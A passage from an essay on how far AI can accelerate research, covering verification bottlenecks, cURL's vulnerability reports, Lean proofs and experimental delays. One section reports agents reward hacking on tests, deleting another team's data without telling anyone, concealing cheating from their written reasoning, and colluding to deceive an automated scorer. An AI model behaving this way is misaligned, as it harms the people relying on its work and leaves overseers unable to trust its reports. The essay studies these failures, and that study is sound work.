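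There is better evidence that models can persuade people in conversation. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss research in which talking to an AI system shifted voters' preferences between candidates. In other work, chatbots that presented evidence caused a lasting drop in people's belief in conspiracy theories, so the same ability can correct falsehoods.

For propaganda, throughput could matter most in conversation, because a data centre can run thousands of conversations at once while a human campaigner can hold only one serious one. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a conversation in which the model writes 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, costs 8 cents plus the cost of processing the other person's messages. The output for a million such conversations would cost about $80,000. But the people in the experiments had agreed to take part,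 and a propagandist would have to find a million people willing to talk politics with a stranger or a machine. The experiments show how people might respond once they are listening, and the campaigns that OpenAI and Graphika describe mostly failed to get that far.

### Can models loosen these limits?

Laboratory skill and access to an audience may not be fixed limits, since models could help people overcome them too. The novice trial gives this some support. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without models managed it, and models seemed to help most on this task. On the task where models often gave wrong answers, bad information was part of the problem, and newer models may well have corrected it. So the trial doesn't show that a lack of hands-on skill will keep holding beginners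 back.

The study also left out some other obstacles. The researchers provided a working laboratory with the materials in stock, and they split the work into separate tasks. Someone working alone would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and make the parts of the work fit together. A model can give advice about this but can't supply the laboratory or materials, and giving the advice a hundred times faster doesn't help much.

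The more serious version of the reply is that the number of people who succeed depends on how many try as well as on the share of them who succeed. The trial measured only the share, among volunteers paid to attend. A model that encouraged more people to start could raise the total without making anyone more skilled. Even a small change in the share could matter. If better guidance meant that an obstacle stopped 98 people in 100 instead of 99, twice as many would get past it. To detect a change from 1% to 2% reliably, a trial would need more than 2,000 people in each group, about 30 times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had. This is Amodei's worry about malicious people gaining expert ability, which doesn't depend on how fast models work.

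New propagandists compete for space with each other as well as with everyone else. If models let a thousand more groups write publishable articles, editors will receive far more submissions but have no more space to print them. Some fakes will get through, especially at small outlets with few staff to check who a contributor is. But outlets can also become more careful. NBC News found that the Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake Iranian journalists, and the outlet has since taken down their author pages. An editor who has had to do that will probably ask the next unknown contributor for more than a well-written article.

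## Can checking keep up with output?

An editor needs time to check whether an unknown contributor exists, while a propagandist with a chatbot needs less and less time to write. The same imbalance arises wherever people need to know that a model's output is correct before they use it. Verification means establishing that the output is correct, whether with a proof checker, a test, an experiment or a human reviewer.

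Suppose agents produce P results a day, a share q of them is correct, and checkers can get through V results a day. The number of results a day that anyone can rely on is then

U = q × min(P, V)

where min means the smaller of the two. If agents write 200 code changes a day, 80% of them are good and reviewers can read 50, the team gains 40 reliable changes a day. Doubling the number of agents leaves it at 40, but doubling the speed of review raises it to 80.

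People can also use results without checking them. If 80% of changes are correct, using them unchecked is still beneficial on average as long as an error does less than four times as much harm as a correct change does good. That is probably true of a script that draws an internal chart, but not of a change to a payment system. The limit on checking therefore matters most where mistakes do serious harm. Even where they do little, somebody needs a fair idea of q, the share of changes that are correct, to judge whether checking can be skipped.

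### What different kinds of work cost to check

The costs in this table are rough orders of magnitude, and individual cases vary a great deal.

| Kind of work | How to check one result | Rough cost | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | Computer time only | The statement may not be the intended one |
| Code with tests | Run the tests | Seconds to hours of computer time | Anything the tests don't cover |
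| Code without tests | Read it | Minutes to days of an expert's time | Whatever the reader overlooks |
| Data analysis | Redo it, then repeat it on fresh data | Days | The conclusion may claim more than the numbers support |
| Laboratory claim | Repeat the experiment | Weeks to months, plus materials | The result may not hold under other conditions |

The clearest evidence of faster discovery comes from the upper rows. *How much has discovery accelerated?* points out that fields that measure progress with a single number generally have problems whose solutions are easy to check, whereas physicists, chemists and biologists mostly rely on their peers' judgement. Faster progress in those sciences would therefore be harder both to achieve and to measure.

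A model can produce data analysis almost as easily as code, but no program can certify the analysis. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* warns of "industrial-scale p-hacking" if thousands of agents work on one open dataset. P-hacking means trying analyses until one of them looks significant by chance.

Suppose 1,000 agents each test a different hypothesis on the same brain recordings, and 20 of the hypotheses are true. If the test detects 80% of real effects and accepts 5% of false hypotheses at the usual threshold, the agents will report 16 real effects and 49 false ones. The article suggests borrowing a method from machine-learning competitions, whose organisers release some data for exploration and keep the rest private. Repeating the 65 positive tests on private data would leave about 13 real effects and 2 false ones.

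Testing results on a private half of the recordings is a large improvement for little work, but agents must not be able to keep trying until something passes on that half too. The test can't correct a fault in how the laboratory collected the recordings, because the private half would have the same fault.

### Finding 50 real results among 1,000

Many searches produce far more false leads than real ones. Suppose a model reports 1,000 candidate findings, of which 50 are real. An automatic filter keeps 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones, so it passes on 45 real findings and 95 false ones. If a person takes 30 minutes to check each one, checking all 140 takes 70 hours, and about two thirds of them are false.

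The filter is still well worth having. Without it, people would need 500 hours to find all 50 real findings, or ten hours per finding. With it, they need about an hour and a half per finding, but they miss five of the 50.

A 90% accurate filter gives such poor results because there are 19 false candidates for every real one. If it let through 1% of the false candidates instead of 10%, the reading would take 27 hours. A better model doesn't necessarily reduce the reading, though. If 200 of the 1,000 candidates were real, the same filter would pass on 180 real and 80 false. Less than a third of those would be false, but reading them all would take 130 hours, and people would have four times as many real findings to act on.

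### How cURL's problem changed

Within two years, the volunteers and staff who maintain cURL have gone from receiving too many false reports to receiving too many true ones. Daniel Stenberg, cURL's founder and still a lead developer, has described the change in *The pressure* and other posts on his blog.

cURL began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. The scheme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000, and in most years more than 15% of reports described a real one. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in long, convincing reports in which a model had made up the flaw. Disproving one could take a long time. Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive, and kept up a policy of banning and publicly ridiculing anyone who sent such reports.

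The false reports nearly stopped within months. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that they have been "practically gone" since spring 2026, and in April he said the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities was back to 15% to 16%. When someone on social media asked why quality had risen so suddenly, he replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the payments probably helped too, since he noticed a sharp drop in reports soon afterwards. But that can't explain why the number of reports then rose above its old level while their quality improved.

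By late May cURL was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities had also at least tripled, so the team had roughly six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. For each one, somebody has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write the fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and write a public notice. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this work.

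He can't ignore the reports, because some are important. In September a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in cURL in a long time, and the team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

The team's latest measure, in place since 26 October, is to ask people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg explains how outsiders can take part. He acknowledges that each report takes as much work as before, and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. He also plans to reject more reports of flaws that appear only under unlikely combinations of settings.

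People who report flaws can make their reports easier to check. Stenberg asks for a short opening paragraph written by a human, a program that triggers the flaw and a proposed fix. Models have made the program and the fix much easier to supply. A maintainer who can run a demonstration learns in minutes what might otherwise take hours of reading, so the reporter takes on part of the work of verification. But the same models also pad reports to hundreds of lines, which gives maintainers more to read.

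### Code review at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck as its engineers produce more code, even though people inside a company can agree on what they want to receive. If reviewing an engineer's changes used to take colleagues an hour a day, reviewing eight times as much code at the same pace would take their whole working day. The company also has more new ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue, so someone has to choose among them.

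The pressure extends well beyond one company. GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is kept, recorded about a billion saved changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, about fourteen times the 2025 rate. Those counts include trivial changes, most of which nobody would have reviewed anyway, so the need for review has probably grown less than fourteenfold.

Anthropic now has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it joins the main code. To test this, the company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website. It estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of those bugs before they reached users.

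Catching a third of these bugs is useful, since people had already missed them. But the figure doesn't account for the false alarms the reviewer would have raised over the same period, each of which would have taken up some of an engineer's time. The other two thirds of the bugs would still have caused incidents, so this evidence would not have justified ending human review at Anthropic.

cURL's experience also suggests that the two kinds of review complement each other. Stenberg finds human reviewers much better at keeping a change in line with the design of the whole program. When the humans can find nothing more to object to in a complicated change, though, the automated reviewers often still find an issue or two, and most of those are worth fixing. Using both gives better code, but it doesn't save the human's time.

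### More papers for the same referees

Mathematicians posted 377 papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, on arXiv in January 2026, close to the 2025 monthly average of 368. In July they posted 743. METR rightly warns against treating submissions as a count of discoveries. Submissions are a better measure of the demand for checking, since a wrong paper takes at least as long to referee as a right one. If every paper went to a journal that required two referees, July's papers would need 732 more referee reports than January's, from much the same group of mathematicians.

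The Transmitter's article suggests that this sorting of papers by quality and importance may be the first part of the scientific system to fail. Referees increasingly use AI, even where a journal's guidance forbids it. Such bans are hard to enforce, and a referee with twice as many papers to read has a strong reason to ignore them. AI might eventually referee more rigorously than people, because an agent has time to examine the data and code behind every claim, which human referees seldom manage. But people would still have to trust its judgment about which papers deserve their attention, which is partly a matter of taste.

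### What a Lean proof settles

Lean gives mathematicians a much better way to check correctness alone. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. If the program accepts the whole proof, the theorem follows, no matter who or what wrote the proof or how long it is. Nobody has to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof to check it, which would take one person about 24 years at ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year.

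Someone still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, because Lean can't check whether they express what the author meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that customers can't overdraw an account, and writes that the balance minus the withdrawal is never below zero. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 5 equals 0. The statement is therefore true for any withdrawal, and Lean will accept a proof of it even though it doesn't rule out overdrafts.

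This risk is small for a famous problem, because many experts will examine the statement, which may be only a few lines long. It is larger when several hundred lesser results are released at once, because perhaps nobody will examine their statements. The risk also grows if a model writes the statement as well as the proof, since training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards statements that are easier to prove than the intended ones.

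A Lean proof also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Naskręcki expected people to understand few of the million proofs he predicted. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs the fact, such as an engineer relying on a bound, but it matters to mathematicians because they often value a proof mainly for methods they can use elsewhere.

Most new papers still have no Lean version. That may change quickly, since OpenAI's models translated the local smoothing proof into Lean within a day of finding it. Referees could then let a computer check the proof and spend their time judging whether the statement is right and the result matters.

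### Agents that pass the check without doing the work

Tests for code are less secure than a proof checker, because an agent can often pass them without doing what the user wanted. Researchers call this cheating or reward hacking. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes data on how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rates below are averages over 25 scenarios.

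| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Anyone who checked only the free space would have counted this as a success. Faisal also notes that the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. The difference between 1% and 50% is real, and it should matter to anyone choosing a model for unsupervised work.

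Even a low rate of cheating can make results on hard tasks unreliable. Suppose an agent cheats on 4% of its attempts and every cheat passes the test. If it solves 90% of the tasks without cheating, about one pass in 23 is false. If it solves only 10%, as it might on hard research problems, two in seven are false. So cheating does the most damage where real successes are rare and people most want to believe a reported one.

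*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how often 22 models cheated on 23 computer security tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37% of the passes came from cheating. Stern instructions reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased it in four of the models. The models date from July or earlier, and the tasks give more opportunity to cheat than most office work.

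The measured rate of cheating also depends on how it is detected. Kouremetis contrasts these results with an audit by NIST, the US standards institute, which found cheating in 0.3% of the records from one security benchmark. NIST used an AI tool to search old records, then had people confirm each case, and it warned that the tool might have missed some. The 0.3% is a share of all records and the 37% is a share of successes, so they aren't directly comparable, but this difference explains only a small part of the gap.

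Evaluators can't rely on a model's own account to find out whether it cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it. When researchers asked afterwards, the models said their behaviour was wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often contained nothing about the cheating. AISI therefore uses an AI monitor to search the records and has people review the transcripts behind every result it publishes. It says this work delays reliable results, and that evaluators may have too little time for it if releases speed up.

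One way to reduce that work is to design the task so that cheating leaves evidence. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in a set of programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This removes the need for a human or AI judge, both of which can be unreliable. However, it measures only how often agents take the planted shortcuts, and in real work people have to worry about shortcuts they didn't plant.

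### Can models check models?

If human attention is the limit, models could do the checking. They read much faster than they write, so the chips that produce a thousand candidate findings can easily examine them too. In the formula, V would then grow with P.

A checker is less useful the more it repeats the mistakes of the steps before it. In the example of 1,000 candidates, one filter left 45 real findings and 95 false ones. A second filter that is just as accurate, but errs independently, would leave about 40 real and 10 false. People would then need 25 hours instead of 70 to review the findings, and only a fifth of what they read would be wrong. If both filters err on exactly the same findings, the second one removes nothing. If every copy of the model wrongly accepts the same 60 of the 95 false findings, those 60 will remain after a hundred passes, and each pass will look like further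 confirmation.

*The Industrialization of Research*, an essay on automated science, asks who catches the errors when the systems that produce results and the systems that check them have the same biases. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that a model may be an especially poor judge of its own results.

In May 2026, a scan of cURL with Claude Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The model had compared every candidate with the source code a second time before recording it. After several hours of work, cURL's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were behaviours that cURL's documentation already describes. Rereading the code couldn't have corrected those three, because the mistake was about what the program is supposed to do. A checker given the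 documentation might have caught them.

The models were much better at telling whether something was wrong at all. The same scan listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. In another batch of 45 AI findings, Stenberg counted 36 bugs and about five real vulnerabilities, so roughly nine in ten described a genuine fault. Three were not bugs. In the remaining finding, the model had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Someone who let a model apply all the fixes unread would have made cURL less safe there and had no reason to look.

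Models therefore seem to be good at checking work when a fault causes a visible failure, such as a crashed test or a failed proof step, and worse at judging what people intended or how much something matters. Claude would have caught a third of past bugs at Anthropic, which fits this pattern, but that figure may overstate what it will catch in future. Anthropic presents those bugs as its engineers' mistakes. Claude now writes most of the new code, so it will increasingly be reviewing its own mistakes, which it is probably less likely to notice.

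Using another company's model as the checker should help, as should giving the checker information the producer lacked, such as the result of running the program. Neither guarantees independence, since companies train their models on much of the same text. Separation can also fail. Faisal reports that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have worked in isolation on a security test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. It would have been a mistake to count them as 1,200 independent opinions.

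People can measure how far to trust a checker without redoing all its work. AISI estimated how much cheating its monitor misses by testing it on cases people had already found by hand. That estimate covers only the kinds of cheating people can recognise, so AISI still treats the rates of cheating it reports as minimums.

Reviewers can also check a random sample of the results the checker accepted. If they examine 300 and find none wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the accepted results are wrong. At 30 minutes each, this takes 150 hours, whether there are ten thousand results or ten million. For routine code or minor theorems, that may be enough human checking, provided the reviewers can recognize errors. But among ten million results, an error rate below 1% could still mean up to 100,000 errors. The sample doesn't show which results are wrong, so a hospital that wanted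 to use a particular result would still have to check it.

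## What cannot be hurried?

To find out whether a treatment works, a hospital has to give it to patients and wait, and the wait is just as long if a language model came up with the treatment. Most research outside mathematics and software includes steps that require waiting like this. These steps often have to happen in order, because researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next.

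Suppose a project needs n rounds of experiments in order, and each round takes time d to plan and interpret and time e to run. The project then takes

T = n × (d + e)

A project with ten rounds of experiments, each needing two weeks of thinking and four weeks in the laboratory, would take 60 weeks. Models that did all the thinking instantly would cut that to 40. If they also chose the experiments so well that four rounds were enough, the project would take 16 weeks. Once thinking takes no time, any further gain has to come from shorter experiments or fewer rounds.

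### Amodei's five limits

Amodei asks what will limit progress once intelligence is plentiful, and he lists five candidates. He gives the example of an air force with too few planes, which gains little from hiring more pilots.

The most obvious limit is the speed of the outside world. Even a fast model has to wait for cells and animals to grow, hardware to be built, and people to reply. Many experiments also build on earlier ones, so Amodei thinks a large project such as curing a cancer may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence could reduce.

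A field can also lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them. If two theories predict the same result for every recorded collision, thinking harder won't show which is right. Amodei suspects that even superintelligent physicists might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Some systems are too complex to predict far ahead. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, which asks how three objects, such as stars, move under each other's gravity. The motion is usually chaotic, so small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting positions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

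People impose limits too, through laws, habits and institutions. Amodei says regulation or misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. He also considers parts of the clinical trial system needlessly slow. But some of these constraints protect people, and he says an AI with the right values wouldn't want to break laws or harm anyone to save time.

Physical laws are the only absolute limits on Amodei's list, though they may be a long way off. For example, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, estimated that an NVIDIA A100 chip uses roughly ten million times that minimum. Engineers could therefore make chips far more energy-efficient before reaching this limit.

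### Which delays could be shorter?

Many of the delays in research aren't imposed by laws of nature. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists those that hold up biomedical projects, and Amodei discusses some of them too. What it would take to shorten them varies greatly.

| Delay | Usual length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on a grant | 12–18 months, often after years of resubmission | Funders deciding sooner |
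| Approval for work on people, animals or protected data | Many months | Faster review, or approval in advance |
| Queue for shared instruments | Varies | Money for more machines and staff |
| Recruiting people for a study | Years | More clinics, or treatments that need smaller trials |
| Breeding mice with the right genes | Many months | Colonies kept ready, or cell models in place of mice |
| Waiting for a disease or for ageing to run its course | Months to decades | An early sign that reliably predicts the outcome |

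Blekhman argues that a model which analyses data ten times faster hardly speeds up a project, whereas funding a proposal within four weeks would save years. That seems right for a researcher whose proposal has already spent years in revision. But faster decisions would not increase total funding, so more of the gain would come from starting projects earlier than from starting more of them.

Running experiments in parallel can save time, but it takes more experiments. Suppose chemists want the lowest of 1,024 temperatures at which a reaction works, and each test takes a week. If they test one temperature at a time, always in the middle of the remaining range, they need ten tests and ten weeks. If they run 31 tests at once, each round divides the range into 32 parts, so two rounds are enough (32 × 32 = 1,024). They finish in two weeks but use 62 tests. With 1,023 tests at once they could finish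 in one week, but no sooner, because each test takes that long.

Amodei attributes much of the length of drug trials to drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, so researchers need a large trial to distinguish its benefit from chance. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. Each group needs 1,600 patients if d is 0.1, but only 64 if d is 0.5. A much better drug would therefore need far fewer volunteers, even under current rules.

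A better drug wouldn't make safety testing much easier. If a side effect harms one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the effect takes two years to appear, they also have to wait two years.

Amodei's example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which took nine months, though he thinks about two would have been possible. Those vaccines were an unusually favourable case, because they worked very well and the infection was common, so researchers soon had enough cases to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. Amodei thinks about a year per drug, with many drugs in development at once and a few attempts at each, would be fast enough for his forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Three one-year attempts would fit easily in that period, but if a drug against ageing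 needed ten years of follow-up, a single attempt would take up all of it. This is why he emphasises finding reliable early signs of ageing.

### What automated laboratories have done

Robots can shorten the part of an experiment in which people handle samples. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic materials and identifies them by how their crystals scatter X-rays (diffraction). It uses each result to refine the next attempt. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), A-Lab made 36 compounds from a list of 57 in 17 days, or about two a day.

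Those are the corrected figures. The A-Lab team published its results in 2023, and critics questioned whether software could reliably identify the crystals in a powder from diffraction. They also said the team had neglected disorder, in which atoms of different elements share the same positions in a crystal. A disordered material can be a different substance from the ordered one that a computer predicted.

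People took at least two years to agree on what the robots had made in 17 days. In a 2026 correction, the team upheld 36 of its 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. It also now claims only that the materials were new to the system that predicted them. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites the paper under a title that no longer contains the word "novel".

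Models can also predict materials much faster than laboratories can make them. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, has greatly increased the number of predicted crystals, but Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that its candidates were at once new, credible and useful. At A-Lab's pace, one laboratory would need 82 years to attempt 100,000 predicted materials. A hundred laboratories could do it in ten months, because no attempt depends on another. Spending more on laboratories can therefore shorten the delay, provided the predicted materials are worth making.

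Better experimental design can also help. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) gives the example of thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. If a laboratory made them as dense pieces in the shape its instruments need, it could measure how well they work without first compacting or cutting them.

In biology, most of the reported speed-ups are in the thinking. Blekhman describes two systems that featured in *Nature* in 2026, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. Both took hours to do reading, planning and interpretation that would take a team weeks or months. FutureHouse used Robin to find a possible drug for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that blinds many people. FutureHouse's later system, Kosmos, supposedly does six months of research in a day, but that figure comes from early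 users' estimates, and people judge poorly how much time AI saves them.

According to a reader's comment under Blekhman's essay, Robin had proposed an experiment using material from the eye's light-sensing cells and cells taken directly from eye tissue. That may have been the better experiment, but the laboratory used beads and a standard cell line instead because they were easier to get and quicker to work with.

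Capable, a company in San Francisco, says it can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. To work this fast, the company built its own facility for testing in mice, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. The 24 hours covers only the first experimental data, and much more testing is needed to show that a drug works in people. Still, its experience supports Blekhman's argument that the largest time savings come from reorganising the laboratory.

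### How much can slow tasks hold back the rest?

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a way to calculate this. He treats research as a set of tasks, each with an output r, and makes the rate of progress proportional to a kind of average:

progress = [average of r^θ]^(1/θ)

The number θ (theta) sets how strongly a weak task holds back the others. At θ = 1, the formula is the ordinary average. At θ = −1, Jones's main example, it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and AI raises one output to 1,000. The ordinary average rises to about 500, but the harmonic mean rises only to just under 2. An elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 corresponds to θ = −1, so extra output at one task is a poor substitute for output at another.

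Jones then assumes that a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the most progress. In his model, people can do every task equally well, while machines can do only some, and wages and machine prices do not change. In US and OECD data, people account for about two thirds of research spending, so he gives machines the other third.

If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast, the product of two gains of 1.5. The machine tasks caused a third of the delay, so removing that delay makes research 1.5 times as fast, as under Amdahl's law. The laboratory can also move the third of its budget that it spent on machines to the remaining tasks, which makes their output 1.5 times as high.

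At θ = −1, if the tasks that AI can't do used to take a share k of the budget, progress can speed up by a factor of at most 1/k².

| What AI does infinitely well | Share of the old budget for everything else | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All the machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All of those and a quarter of the human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All of those and half of the human tasks | 1/3 | 9 |
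| All of those and nine tenths of the human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

The first row is there because much of the non-human spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments such as telescopes, which AI can't replace. The main result, in the lower rows, is that the speed-up depends mostly on how many tasks AI can take over. Being extremely good at only a few of them helps surprisingly little. To make progress ten times as fast, AI has to take over about half of the tasks that people now do. If it takes over 80% of them, it only has to be about ten times as productive as machines are today. But if people have to do more than half of their present research tasks outside a computer, even Amodei's country of geniuses would fall short of a tenfold speed-up.

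The evidence for θ = −1 is reasonable but indirect. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that it was below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. However, they studied how different people's contributions combine, and people's work may combine differently with a machine's. Jones also points out from experience that a computer can do in a minute a calculation on a large economic dataset that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not grown nearly as fast. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, gives a similar example from chip design. AI has cut the time to lay out a circuit from months to hours, but manufacturers still have to get the chip to work reliably and test it.

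Jones assumes that a laboratory can turn the money it saves into more output at the slow tasks, which favors AI. This works if the slow task is reading scans and the laboratory can hire more people to read them. If the slow task is waiting three years to see whether patients survive, extra money doesn't help and the second gain disappears. The limits for a single result would then be 1/k rather than 1/k², or 1.5 instead of 2.25 and 15 instead of 225. His figures also describe only the first effect of better AI. If ideas become harder to find as a field advances, the later gains will be smaller.

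Jones sees room for enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly every task is thinking, and the results of 2026 support this for mathematics. He expects much less in particle physics and drug development. The gains could then shrink again across the economy as a whole, because its growth depends heavily on the sectors that improve slowest.

Even a small speed-up would matter over a long period, though. At 1.8% growth a year, living standards rise about 15-fold in 150 years. If AI made growth 1.44 times as fast, or 2.6% a year, living standards would rise almost 50-fold.

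### Adoption takes time too

A discovery has little effect on most people's lives until someone uses it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is why AI will change the economy over decades, even if the models improve very fast. Developers have to turn a method into products, then people and organisations have to change how they work, and each stage has its own speed limits.

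Their historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, it was hard to find any effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing their old engines with electric motors. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant new ways of hiring, training and organising workers.

In safety-critical work, mistakes add to the delay. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. After failures like this, hospitals have good reason to test the next tool slowly.

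Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to how AI systems learn. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades. Developers couldn't let unfinished software drive millions of cars to learn faster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people, from drugs to economic policy, because societies won't and shouldn't allow unlimited experiments of this kind.

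In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that AI can't remove these obstacles by improving its own design, since they lie outside it. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious. They also write that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because their view concerns what happens after breakthroughs. That is consistent, but it means the proofs of 2026 can't count as evidence against it. A fair test would be how quickly people put new results to use, but their own figures on this are old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

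Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is much stronger for economic benefits than for discovery or misuse. A mathematician can build on a proof the day it appears. In May 2026 they themselves pointed out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. A hospital has to train its staff and satisfy its regulator before it can rely on a new model, while a criminal can use it at once. Slow institutions may therefore delay the benefits of AI more than the harm.

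### Ways around the limits

Amodei accepts that these limits will hold AI back at first but expects intelligence to find more and more ways around them. Biologists with AI might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build the instruments that a field lacks, or make trials cheaper and less often necessary. COVID vaccines and Capable's laboratory are evidence that delays that looked fixed can shrink when people reorganise the work. But people did the reorganising and paid for it in both cases, so neither shows how much AI could do by itself.

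Some of the LessWrong commenters think Amodei concedes too much. One doubted that anyone could be sure a bottleneck has no way around it, when AI might put more thought into a single problem than humanity has ever put into any topic. Another expected humanlike robots to speed up physical experiments at least tenfold. The first commenter is right that nobody has shown most of these limits to be permanent, but we don't know how soon anyone will get past them, and the tenfold figure is a guess.

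Simulation is a more specific proposal. If a computer can predict the result of an experiment, researchers can skip the experiment, and e, the time it takes, falls from weeks to minutes. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best evidence that this can work. It did much better on an important problem than decades of careful physical modelling had. But Jones points out that it hasn't done much to speed up drug design as a whole, because designers also need to know what a drug does to cells, animals and people.

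Heavy use also makes a simulation less reliable. If researchers simulate a million materials and keep the ten with the best scores, they select for errors that raise the score as well as for real quality. This problem grows with the number of candidates. Simulation can greatly reduce the number of experiments, but a laboratory still has to make the selected materials and measure them.

Researchers could also reduce n by choosing better experiments. Amodei notes that the same few people often make the major discoveries in biology. He takes this as a sign that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments, so cleverer researchers would need fewer attempts. That is plausible, but success also brings grants, equipment and good students, which would help the same people succeed again even if they were no better at choosing experiments.

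Researchers could measure this directly with Robin. It ranked its candidate treatments by their scientific rationale, their pharmacology and the published literature, and its developers compared the ranking with experts' preferences. Neither the ranking nor the comparison shows whether the top candidates do better in the laboratory. The commenter on Blekhman's essay suggests adding two or three lower-ranked candidates to each set of tests and comparing their success rate with that of the top candidates over many sets. If the two groups did equally well, the ranking would not help researchers choose which candidates to test, even if experts agreed with it.

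Better choices of drug candidates would probably save more money than time. Suppose one candidate in ten succeeds and each spends seven years in trials. A company then has to test ten candidates, on average, for every drug it brings to market. If models doubled the success rate, it would need to test only five, and could bring out twice as many drugs for the same money, but each drug would still spend seven years in trials.

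## Will the speed-up feed on itself?

A better AI model can help build its successor, whereas a better drug candidate doesn't shorten the next trial. AI speeds up AI research, the research yields better or cheaper models, and those models speed up the research further. If this loop is strong enough, progress could keep accelerating even at a company that hired nobody and bought no more chips.

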